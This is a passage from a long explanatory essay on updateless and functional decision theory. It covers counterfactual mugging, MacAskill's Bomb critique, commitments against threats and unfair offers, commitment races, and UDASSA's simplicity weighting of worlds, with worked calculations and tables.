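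Drescher worried that writing the world-program this way might assume the answer. The agent pays because S appears twice in the world-program, once as the agent and once inside Omega's prediction. A causal decision theorist could replace the second S with a separate, fixed program S1 that happens to give the same answers. Changing S's output would then not change the prediction, and refusing would be better by $50 on average. Drescher agreed that Dai's formulation of such problems was correct but thought that somebody still had to explain why. This is the problem of deciding when two systems run the same procedure, which also arises in FDT with near-copies.

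The answer also depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. If the agent has a chance p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An ordinary agent could ignore No-mega once it met Omega, but an updateless agent has to keep using its original probability. People who defend paying usually reply that we have no more reason to expect No-mega than its mirror image, which rewards those who would pay, so the two roughly cancel out.

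In the mugging, your observations rule out the world where you would gain. Updating can also lead to worse results when your observations only make that world very unlikely. *SUDT*, a 2014 post by Benja Fallenstein, describes a problem in which a million people share the goal of saving humanity. A biased coin lands heads one time in a thousand. After heads, Omega asks all of them to name a side of the coin, and after tails it asks one of them at random. Humanity survives only if everyone who is asked names the side that came up.

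If Omega asks you, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads, because after tails you had only a one-in-a-million chance of being picked. But if everybody reasons that way and says "heads", humanity survives only 0.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% if everybody says "tails".

This example works because everyone wants the same thing. A commenter on the post doubts that UDT handles the mugging correctly, because the theory doesn't allow for ordinary selfishness. If you copy an updateless agent, both copies care equally about the first copy, whereas two copies of a selfish human would each care more about itself.

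### Choosing a whole policy at once

In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chooses the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing this way for every input would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 found an apparent counterexample.

Suppose there are two copies of you. One sees the number 1, the other sees the number 2, and each presses button A or button B. They win $20 between them if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one. A copy that considers only its own button has to guess what the other will press. If both guess that the other will press B, both press A and they win nothing. Under the original theory, the copies can press different buttons if they start with suitable guesses, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

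The revised version, UDT1.1, compares complete policies. There are four here, and two of them win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". If both copies rank the policies and break ties alphabetically, both will settle on the first one and carry out their own part of it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as choosing the mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

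EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over every way E that the worlds might run,

where M(f, E) is the probability that the worlds run as E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values that. The agent can do this calculation before it receives any input. When an input X arrives, it returns f(X). Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this approach policy selection and describe it as one of two recent insights into decision theory.

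Checking every policy is infeasible in practice. If an agent makes ten decisions, each with two possible acts, and receives one of two possible observations between consecutive decisions, it has 1,023 possible histories to plan for and about 10^308 policies. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post that reviews the theory's history, points out that no shortcut works in general, because an environment could reward one particular policy and punish all the others. The post also argues that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about its environment and assumes that the prior already contains it. A real agent would need a way to acquire that information, which UDT1.1 doesn't provide.

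### How this differs from ordinary precommitment

Parfit's hitchhiker can bind himself to pay while he is still in the desert, before the driver decides whether to take him. Nesov notes that if you knew about Omega's game in advance, you could likewise sign a contract, and then even a follower of CDT would hand over the $100.

In the mugging, you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to sign a contract or make a resolution. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it works out on the spot which policy would have looked best from its prior and follows that policy.

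*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* distinguishes updateless agents from resolute ones, who update their beliefs but carry out a plan they made earlier. The two often act alike. Both would pay Omega if the resolute agent had planned to, but a resolute agent who had never thought about such games would have no plan to follow.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes, as a compromise, that you make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. This covers games you haven't heard of yet, and you don't have to believe that paying Omega is rational when the time comes. You do have to bind yourself, though, and that could come too late if someone had already predicted what you would do without the commitment. The post argues that this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting us that accurately.

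Any version that relies on a disposition has to explain why you would act on it. Drescher points out that unless cultivating the disposition takes away your later choice, you will still need a reason to follow it when you choose.

### What the loss can buy

Paying Omega is an example of a value-burning commitment. Where you carry it out, you give up something you value and nothing you cause there makes up for it. Such a commitment can still be worthwhile because of how others respond to it elsewhere, and they can respond in at least three ways:

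| What the loss buys | What you do when the commitment comes due | Where you gain |
|---|---|---|
| A reward from a predictor | Pay $100 after losing the toss | Where the coin landed the other way |
| Fewer threats | Refuse a demand and suffer the harm | Where nobody bothers to threaten you |
| Fairer offers | Turn down an offer that is better than nothing | Where people offer you an even split |

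According to the AI Alignment Forum, agents that follow updateless theories pay the counterfactual mugger, resist simple blackmail and refuse bad bargains. They make the same calculation in all three cases, but in the last two the result also depends on what the other party wants.

### Refusing threats

In a blackmail case from the post on commitment theory, Omega knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat, so it threatens only people it predicts will pay.

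Suppose publication would cost you $1,000 and Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. If you would pay the $100 Omega demands, it threatens you 99% of the time and you lose $99 on average. If you would refuse, it threatens you only 1% of the time, when it has misjudged you, and you lose $10 on average. With these costs, refusing is the better policy as long as Omega is wrong less than about 9% of the time. But when Omega does misjudge you, you lose $1,000 when you could have paid $100.

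Updateless agents also refuse to pay in a puzzle called XOR blackmail, where EDT agents pay. Your house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends you a letter if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay the $100 that the letter asks for. Once you have the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that you don't have termites. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. *UDT1.01* calculates that a policy of paying costs $199 on average, $100 for termites and $99 in payments to Omega, while a policy of refusing costs only the $100 for termites.

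Ignoring every demand that comes with a penalty would be a mistake. If you stop paying your mortgage, the bank will repossess your house to get its money back, whether or not this influences you. In the comments on *How to Give in to Threats without Incentivizing Them*, Mikhail Samin, who wrote the post, agrees that this isn't a threat in the relevant sense. A threat is something the other party does only to change your behaviour and would otherwise prefer not to do.

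A more serious problem is that threateners can commit themselves too. A commenter who works with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that the two sides' positions are symmetrical. You want to refuse whatever the threatener does, so that threatening you is pointless, while the threatener wants to make threats and carry them out whatever you do, so that refusing is pointless. If both commit, the harm happens. The commenter accepts that cooperation among targets, for example, might break the symmetry in their favour, but sees possible advantages for threateners as well. The case for refusing is therefore weaker than the case for paying Omega, because Omega's response to your policy is specified in the problem.

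### Getting fairer offers

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a bargaining game that two people play only once. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse the split, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If offers are in whole dollars and the proposer knows the responder will accept anything above zero, the proposer can offer $1 and keep $9.

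A responder who rejected everything below $5 would give proposers a reason to offer $5, but would destroy the whole $10 whenever someone offered less. Samin recommends a gentler rule from Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, in which the responder accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them.

Suppose $5 is fair and the proposer offers you $3. If you accept with probability q, the proposer can expect $7 × q. That is less than $5 as long as q is below 5/7, or about 71.4%. At 70%, the proposer expects $4.90 and you expect $2.10. The two of you get $7 on average out of a possible $10, so the rule destroys $3. The closer q is to 5/7, the closer this loss gets to its minimum of about $2.86. The limits for three unfair offers are:

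| Offer to you | Accept just under | You expect about | Average value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 | $4.44 |

These losses occur only when someone makes an unfair offer, and a proposer who understands the rule and wants money will offer $5. Whether the rule benefits you depends on how many proposers respond to it. Suppose everyone would offer you $3 if they knew you always accepted. Accepting that offer only 70% of the time costs you an average of 90 cents with each proposer who ignores your policy, and gains you $2 with each one who switches to $5. You gain overall if more than about 31% of them switch.

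*Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that the rule isn't retaliation, since an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. It also recommends going further below the limit as offers get worse, so that a proposer does worse by offering $3 than $4. People already behave a little like this. In the experiments summarised in *Ultimatum Game*, responders almost always accept $5 and reject offers below that more often as they shrink.

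The same method applies to some threats. In Samin's version of chicken, you and another driver head towards each other, and you each lose 100 if you crash. If the other driver has committed to going straight, they get 5 when you swerve, while a fair outcome would give them 2. If you swerve 97% of the time, their expected payoff is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2, so they gain nothing by committing. If they commit anyway, you still face a 3% chance of a crash, which is a serious risk.

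The rule has trouble with repeated offers. Suppose a proposer first offers $1, which you accept about half the time, and then offers $5 if you refuse. The proposer gets about $7 on average and you get about $3. Samin suggests rejecting all early offers and using the rule only on the last one. Another commenter objects that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as learning more about what the goods are worth, and you can't always tell these cases from bargaining tactics.

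It is also unclear whether UDT implies this rule. One commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that formalising a theory that implies such results was an open problem. The calculation also assumes that $5 is fair. If a proposer sincerely thinks $3 is your fair share and never changes their mind, the two of you will together keep losing nearly $3 a game.

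## Is it rational to keep such a commitment once you know which world you are in?

When Omega asks for your $100, you already know the coin landed tails. You would have received the $10,000 only in a world you now know isn't actual, so it is hard to see why you should still pay. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) pays anyway and loses only $100 in this case, the counterfactual mugging, but the same reasoning leads to your death in a case known as Bomb.

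### Bomb

In MacAskill's (2019) *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, you face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs you $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

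Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100 and live. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you should take Left. If your decision procedure outputs "Left", it also did so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. As in the mugging, the calculation compares policies. If your policy is to take Left whatever you see, you burn to death only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10^(−24). If your policy is to take Right when you see a bomb, you almost always lose $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless you would pay more than $10^26 to avoid burning to death.

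MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what each act would bring about, you should choose the one with the best result. FDT violates this principle because you can see the bomb, so you know what each act would bring about, and FDT still tells you to choose the worse one. MacAskill thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would do just as well if someone objects that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of anything. The usual practical reasons for sticking to a harmful policy don't apply here, because nobody is left to trust you or threaten you.

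### Judging policies instead of acts

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that dying in Bomb is like losing a very good bet. As the problem is described, someone who would take Left has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than someone who would take Right, and losing at those odds doesn't make the bet irrational. Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, as Bomb does by giving the predictor's error rate. We should then judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened, including the far more likely outcomes in which Left is empty.

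The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost can't take the stake back, whereas you can still take Right. A defender of FDT can answer that someone who would take the stake back never had those odds, since the predictor would have foreseen it. This answer shows that it is good to be someone who would take Left, but it less clearly shows that taking Left is rational once you can see a bomb there.

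MacAskill objects more generally to judging acts by a prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. You should obviously have the hummus. Demski replies that you would also choose hummus under UDT, because the best policy from the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. In most decisions, following the best policy means doing what an updating agent would do. Bomb is an exception because what you would do on seeing a bomb influences whether there is one.

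Defenders of FDT also point to results. In the paper that introduced the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we should judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. In one of their examples, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, people who would take one box even when they can see inside both usually leave with the million, and people who would take both usually leave with $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this but, like Lewis, still considers two-boxing rational. MacAskill adds that the most useful theory to follow depends on the world you live in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would be better off following any other theory.

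An agent who would refuse to pay Omega or to take Left does worse on average only if the average includes worlds that the agent now knows aren't actual. Critics deny that those worlds should count. Most specialists agree with the critics, and *Functional Decision Theory*, a hostile post from June 2026, estimates that close to zero academic decision theorists accept FDT.

Bomb is also underspecified, as Dai pointed out, because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box, it would have taken Left, so the bomb in front of you means the predictor made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. UDT then recommends Right, like everybody else. If the simulation saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person could reason that the simulation will end as soon as it chooses, so it has nothing to gain or lose, whereas a real person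 who takes Left will burn. Selfish people should therefore take Right. UDT can't give this answer, because it evaluates whole histories of the world, and nothing in those histories marks which person is you.

### Must you actually have made the commitment?

Another commenter replied that even a selfish person, before opening their eyes, would want to bind themselves to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that the person could answer, "No binding commitment was in fact made." Dai didn't know how to reply to that without showing that selfish values of this kind are wrong. This suggests a middle position in which commitments are valuable but give you a reason to act only if you have made them.

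MacAskill's version of this position, global causal decision theory, applies CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. Under this theory, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person you are. Demski objects that followers of CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory if they could choose a decision procedure for their later problems.

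Philosophers studied an everyday version of this problem long before FDT. Suppose you want to watch one episode of a series and then stop. You would rather watch none than two, but you know that after the first episode you will want to watch the second. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts this and watches nothing. A "resolute" chooser, a term from Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), plans to watch one episode and stops after it because that was the plan. The resolute chooser does better, since both choosers prefer one episode to none at every point.

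Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne use a case called Satan's apple to ask whether the person or the decision theory is at fault when someone can't stick to a plan. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so under standard decision theory she should accept every one, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop. The three philosophers conclude that the theory is fine and that Eve merely lacks a useful ability.

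Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. Saying that Eve would have been all right if she could bind herself is just saying that she would have been all right in some other situation. It would be a good excuse if no theory could help an agent who can't bind herself, but some theories can. Meacham's example, committal decision theory, tells you to do whatever you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to. It scores each complete strategy S, which specifies an act for every decision problem, by

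CoEU(S) = Σ c(w given S) · u(w), summed over every possible world w,

where c stands for your initial degrees of belief and u for your initial utilities. You then perform the act that the best strategy specifies for your present situation. Meacham points out that this doesn't require you to have committed yourself earlier. McClennen's theory does, and so do similar theories by Michael Bratman and David Gauthier.

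Several people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable before they learned what they now know. Meacham replies that the strategies already take account of what you have learned. Anyone who insists that a reasonable act must maximise expected utility by your current beliefs is assuming that standard decision theory is right. But committal decision theory also has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, even though she will probably drink.

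### Different reasons to be updateless

People don't follow UDT by default, so they need a reason to start acting as it recommends. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that different reasons support different behaviour. A good test is a mugging in which Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before checking, you think the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. Omega tells you that it is even and asks for the usual $100. Unlike the result of a coin flip, the digit could not have been different.

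One reason to be updateless is self-binding, in which a follower of CDT or EDT resolves now to do whatever she would have wanted to commit to. Her resolution covers coins Omega hasn't tossed and digits she hasn't learned, but it gives her no reason to pay if Omega turns up before she has made it. If Omega made its prediction before the resolution and asks for the money afterwards, she refuses if she started with CDT, because the resolution can't have caused the prediction, but she may pay if she started with EDT, because the resolution is evidence of what Omega predicted.

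You might instead care about what happens in the other world, perhaps because you believe it exists. That can give you a reason to pay even if you never made a commitment, although under orthodox CDT you should still refuse, because nothing you do here affects that world. This reason is hard to extend to the case that uses a digit of pi, because there is no possible world in which the digit is odd, and the post dismisses caring about impossible worlds as nonsensical.

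You might also be unsure whether you are the real person or Omega's simulation, as in Newcomb's problem. In that case, even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to pay if she cares about the real person. But a crude simulation might not decide as you would, and Omega could also simulate someone who reasons as you do but wants different things. The argument also assumes that Omega may be deceiving you about the coin.

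| Why you act updatelessly | Do you pay if you never made a commitment? | Do you pay if Omega uses a digit of pi? |
|---|---|---|
| You bound yourself | No | Yes, if you did so before learning the digit |
| You care about the other world | Yes, if you think it is likely enough to exist | Hard to justify |
| You may be Omega's simulation | Yes, if you care about the real person | Unclear |

These reasons also lead to different choices in Bomb. If you never bound yourself, self-binding gives you no reason to take Left. If you may be the simulation and you care about the real person, you have a reason to take Left, because someone who would take it almost never sees a bomb outside the simulation. Caring about other worlds supports taking Left only if you think there are vast numbers of others like you who will each save $100.

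According to the post, most of the persuasive force comes from a fourth motive, dissatisfaction with the alternatives. Theories that update have to assign a probability to your being one observer instead of another, and some ways of doing this lead people to accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. But rejecting those theories doesn't settle which prior to use with UDT.

### Why the rest of the prior matters

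Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines that Omega comes back every week, forever, to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted you would pay. Judged from the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so UDT keeps paying. After a hundred weeks you have handed over $10,000 for the benefit of a world that never came about. Demski suspects that many readers will feel foolish by then, and even more so if Omega uses the same digit of pi every week.

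Demski's other example is Lizard World. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living among lizards who value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. You can see that you are on Earth, but UDT still counts the lizards' reward, so it never pays Omega if that reward is worth more than $4,950. If your prior gave Lizard World only a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $4.95 billion would be enough to make UDT refuse.

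An agent can't simply leave such worlds out of its prior. It needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, and a broad prior like the universal distribution gives some weight to a great many strange worlds. As with No-mega, these worlds might cancel out, but nothing guarantees that their weights and rewards match. So UDT pays the mugger only if nothing else in the prior gives the agent a big enough reason to refuse. People who describe the problem usually assume this without saying so.

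The same is true of Bomb. If your prior included a one-in-100,000 chance that somebody would put a bomb in Left whatever you were going to do, taking Left would be the better policy only if you valued not burning to death at less than $10 million.

Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning, under which an agent may disregard an observation at first but must eventually take it into account. For example, an agent might always act on the beliefs it had ten weeks earlier. This agent pays every time if Omega tosses a new coin each week, but stops after ten payments if Omega keeps using one coin. It also stops trying to please the lizards once it has been on Earth long enough. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and recognises that an agent that updates at all may want to turn itself into one that doesn't. But as far as Demski knows, nobody has proved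 that a fully updateless agent would want to stay as it is. UDT does best according to a prior that the agent trusts, but we are still working out which prior to trust.

*Open-minded updatelessness* develops a related idea for agents who haven't thought of every possibility. Alice is playing chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. Suppose, for illustration, that she gets 1 if only the predictor swerves, 0 if she swerves, and −9 if they crash. She plans to drive straight whatever happens, because a predictor who foresees this will swerve. Then the predictor drives straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve.

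If the probability of a crazy predictor is p, driving on is worth (1 − p) − 9p, or 1 − 10p, so it was the better plan only if p was below 10%. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan anyway and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given crazy predictors at the start, and swerves if the answer is, say, 20%. Unlike someone updating in the ordinary way, she doesn't raise the 20% after seeing the predictor drive on.

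Because Alice is open-minded, a sane predictor can exploit her by driving on just to make her think of crazy predictors, which leads her to swerve. The post shows that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best from its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. It favors following that policy, and leaves open whether agents should also revise their values as they revise their priors.

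### Commitment races

Alice might have thought of crazy predictors if she had taken longer to commit, but she had a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who care only about consequences want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can end in disaster. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does best by swerving. If both do this at the same time, they crash.

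The agents don't have to observe each other for this to happen. If I can work out what you will demand just by thinking about you, doing so may leave me as the one who has to give in, like the driver in a game of chicken who still has a steering wheel. So we each have a reason to commit before thinking about the other.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the subject, argues that updateless agents don't necessarily avoid these races, even though learning of a threat doesn't by itself make them give in. An agent that lets its actions depend on what others do is less likely to crash but easier to exploit. A UDT agent uses its prior to decide whether to let its actions depend on others in this way. If two updateless agents each start out thinking that the other will probably give way, both may commit to driving on. It doesn't help to learn everything first and then decide which facts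 to use, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned.

Yudkowsky expects sane agents to avoid commitment races because they can apply his rule for the ultimatum game. Under this rule, they accept unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, however early the other side committed. He also denies that updateless agents ever need to avoid information, since they can learn a fact and still respond as their past selves would have wanted.

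Soto replies that the difficulty is deciding in advance which facts your actions should depend on, and that agents with different priors or different ideas of fairness will decide differently. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Improving a Go program makes it better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself, and bargaining with equally clever opponents may be more like playing the copy. Dai, who has thought about these races on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's rule to other games. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a basic problem he can't yet solve, and says he was only describing properties a solution should have.

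In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution. Two agents have to divide a pie, and each commits to a demand before learning anything about the other's. If each demands 49%, there is no conflict. If each demands 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Each penalty increases the other, but only up to a limit. Each side's final share x satisfies x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so both get 47%. By the same rule, they would get 35% each if both demanded 55%, and 20% each if both demanded 60%.

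The additional penalty discourages gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other side asked for only 30%, and would still get 49% if the other side asked for 51%.

The proposal relied on both agents remaining ignorant of each other until they had committed. The author soon became less sure that this was possible, because one agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately. The author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, yielding to anyone who made an unconditional demand before realising that the agent would add this exception. The exception prevents some fights, and it doesn't seem to encourage such demands, because it excludes anyone who was counting on it. But if agents add exceptions like this, the winners will be those who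 make extreme demands without thinking ahead, and the race to commit may start again. The author now claims only that if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, the rule keeps that overlap from becoming a disaster.

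## What does weighting worlds by simplicity add to the argument, and where does it fail?

An updateless agent needs a weight for every world in which its choice makes a difference. In the counterfactual mugging, a fair coin gives a weight of one half each to the world where you pay and the world where you gain. No coin sets the weights for worlds with different laws of physics, but the universal distribution weights them by the length of their programs. This lets you calculate whether the gains in other worlds outweigh your loss, rather than just suppose that other worlds might gain.

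### Why the weights need a finite total

Matolcsi illustrates the problem with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. If you have infinitely many copies, carrying one keeps infinitely many of them dry and burdens infinitely many others for nothing. The benefits and costs are both infinite, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Comparing whole arrangements of people doesn't help. An endless grid of four-person houses with three happy people in each seems better than a grid with only one happy person in each. But you can turn the first grid into the second just by moving people between houses, because both contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people.

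Weights that shrink fast enough solve this. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so if no world can be worth more than 100 points, the weighted sum can't exceed 100. Matolcsi thinks that someone who believes in only one world needs such weights too, since there are infinitely many hypotheses about what that world is like.

The sum can still be infinite if there is no limit on how much a world may contain. Suppose that for every n there is a world with an n-bit program and 4^n happy planets. The 10-bit world has a weight of 1/1,024 and about a million planets, so it adds 1,024 to the total. The 20-bit world adds about a million, and the contributions keep growing.

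UDASSA deals with this by weighting moments as well as worlds. A program first generates a world and then picks out one moment of one observer's experience in it. If generating the world takes w bits and finding the moment takes another l bits, the moment's weight is

2^(−w) × 2^(−l) = 2^(−(w + l)).

As with whole programs, no set of instructions for finding a moment may be the beginning of another set, so the second factors add up to at most 1 within each world. The total weight of all the moments in a 10-bit world is therefore at most 1/1,024, whether the world contains a million planets or infinitely many.

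A simpler method would weight worlds by their programs and then treat all the observers in a world equally. *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, points out that this brings back the problem of infinite ethics when a world contains infinitely many copies of you. Any equal positive share adds up to an infinite total across infinitely many people.

### From a mailing list to Carlsmith's critique

Dai proposed UDASSA in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. The cryptographer Hal Finney became its main advocate there. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) uses the universal distribution to describe what exists and the self-selection assumption to describe how we relate to it, and says he is more confident in the first. In another message, *Re: Which is Fundamental?*, he calls the step from weighting universes to weighting observers "a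 bit problematic".

According to Rice's page, Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in 2011, and credited Dai after learning of the earlier version. Christiano applied it to a puzzle about simulated minds. Suppose a mind runs on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick, and someone slices the computer into two working computers, each one atom thick. If there are now two minds, it is hard to say when the second appeared. Under UDASSA, that doesn't have to matter, because the total weight is the same before and after the slicing. Before it, two descriptions of equal length pick out the mind, one for each layer. Afterwards, one description picks out each thin computer.

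The theory assumes that the shortest program for your experiences has one part that generates a world and another that finds you in it. Finney thought this was probably true, because writing out your experiences directly would take far more bits. In a November 2021 critique, Carlsmith replied that these aren't the only two options. For example, a shorter program might use the same bits both to generate the world and to find you in it.

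Carlsmith's main objection is that UDASSA gives identical people different weights. Suppose God puts a million identical men in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to find one is to give his room number in binary. On a machine where each extra digit divides the weight by three, the man in room 1 has 27 times the weight of the man in room 10, which is 1010 in binary.

Suppose you wake up once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering the other time. Room 2 needs one more digit, so UDASSA gives you a 75% chance of being in room 1. Someone offers you a bet that wins $30 if you are in room 1 and loses $70 if you are in room 2. The bet seems to be worth 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5. But you will get the same offer both times, and accepting both will certainly lose you $40.

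Carlsmith concedes that some unequal weighting may be unavoidable if there are infinitely many Joes, since equal probabilities for all of them can't add up to 1. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page adds, in the theory's favour, that compared with any other rule for weighting observers, it can be off by at most a factor that depends on that rule's complexity.

It is also very hard to know what UDASSA implies. Room numbers are only a guess at the shortest way to find someone. Carlsmith imagines ten identical people in a row. From left to right, their doors show the first ten prime numbers and their hats get smaller. Nobody knows whether a machine could describe "smallest prime" or "largest hat" in fewer bits, and the true shortest description of the person on the left may use neither. Christiano's answer about the sliced computer has the same weakness, because it assumes that the shortest descriptions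 pick out layers of atoms.

### Paying when the gain is in another program

Suppose you can give up $100 in this world so that a copy of you gains $10,000 in a world with a different program. Assume that finding you here takes as many bits as finding the copy there. If the copy's world needs k more bits than this one, the copy's gain is worth $10,000 × 2^(−k) by this world's standards:

| Extra bits | Weight relative to this world | Weighted gain | Pay $100? |
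|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/8 | $1,250 | Yes |
| 6 | 1/64 | $156.25 | Yes |
| 7 | 1/128 | $78.13 | No |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $9.77 | No |

The two sides balance when 2^k = 100, so k is about 6.6. If the copy's world needs fewer extra bits than that, you should pay. If it needs 10 extra bits, you should refuse, even though the copy gains a hundred times what you lose.

The bits needed to locate a person count too. If the copy's world needs three extra bits and the copy takes four more bits to find than you do, the total is seven and you should refuse. But gains from different worlds can add up. One world with 10 extra bits is worth less than $100, while eleven such worlds are worth about $107 together. So you would need to know roughly how many worlds respond to your choice, as well as how long their programs are.

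These calculations don't apply to a coin tossed inside a single program. If one program generates both branches of a quantum coin toss, the branches share the same laws and starting conditions, and "heads" takes as many bits to specify as "tails", so their weights are equal. A $10,000 gain in one branch then outweighs a $100 loss in the other by 100 to 1. The case for paying Omega is therefore strongest when program length doesn't affect the weights. If fixed laws settle how the coin lands, the other result needs a different program, whose extra bits lower its weight and weaken the case for paying.

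Longer runs of tosses are a problem for the simplest version of UDASSA. After 1,000 quantum tosses, specifying a typical branch takes about 1,000 bits, whereas specifying "all heads" takes very few. The theory therefore implies that you should expect the seemingly random results of quantum experiments to follow a short algorithm. Matolcsi finds this suspicious and prefers a version in which programs describe probability distributions instead of particular outcomes. One short program can describe 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Each exact sequence still gets a tiny weight from that program, but the patternless sequences together get nearly all of it, so you should expect to find yourself in one of them.

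### Changing the machine can reverse the answer

All these bit counts depend on the choice of universal computer. Suppose that on machine U this world takes 200 bits and the copy's world takes 205. The gain is then worth $10,000/32 = $312.50, so you should pay. On machine V, the same two worlds take 200 and 210 bits, so the gain is worth $9.77 and you should refuse.

The invariance theorem allows much larger shifts than that. If each machine needs a 50-bit program to imitate the other, switching machines can change the length of each world's program by up to 50 bits. A gap of 5 bits on one machine could then be anywhere from −95 to 105 bits on the other. At 105 bits, giving up $100 would be worthwhile only if the copy gained more than about $4 × 10^33.

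A forecaster can hope to overcome this with evidence. If each observation is twice as likely in one world as in another, thirty observations multiply the odds by about a billion, so two forecasters whose machines differed by 5 bits will end up nearly certain of the same world. Matolcsi objects in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that nobody has unlimited evidence when deciding whether to open a door, but each observation still helps.

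An agent that never updates doesn't get this help. Its observations determine which part of its policy it carries out, but they don't change the weights in its sum. After a lifetime in the world where it pays, it will still weight the other world at 1/32 if it started with machine U and 1/1,024 if it started with machine V. The argument for paying requires the agent to keep counting worlds that its evidence has ruled out, so the agent can't also use that evidence to correct a badly chosen machine.

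This undermines the usual reason for adopting the universal distribution. In a comment on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014), Dai said the original motivation for Solomonoff induction was less that its prior is the right one than that it would eventually predict almost as well as any computable rival, which is an advantage only for agents that learn.

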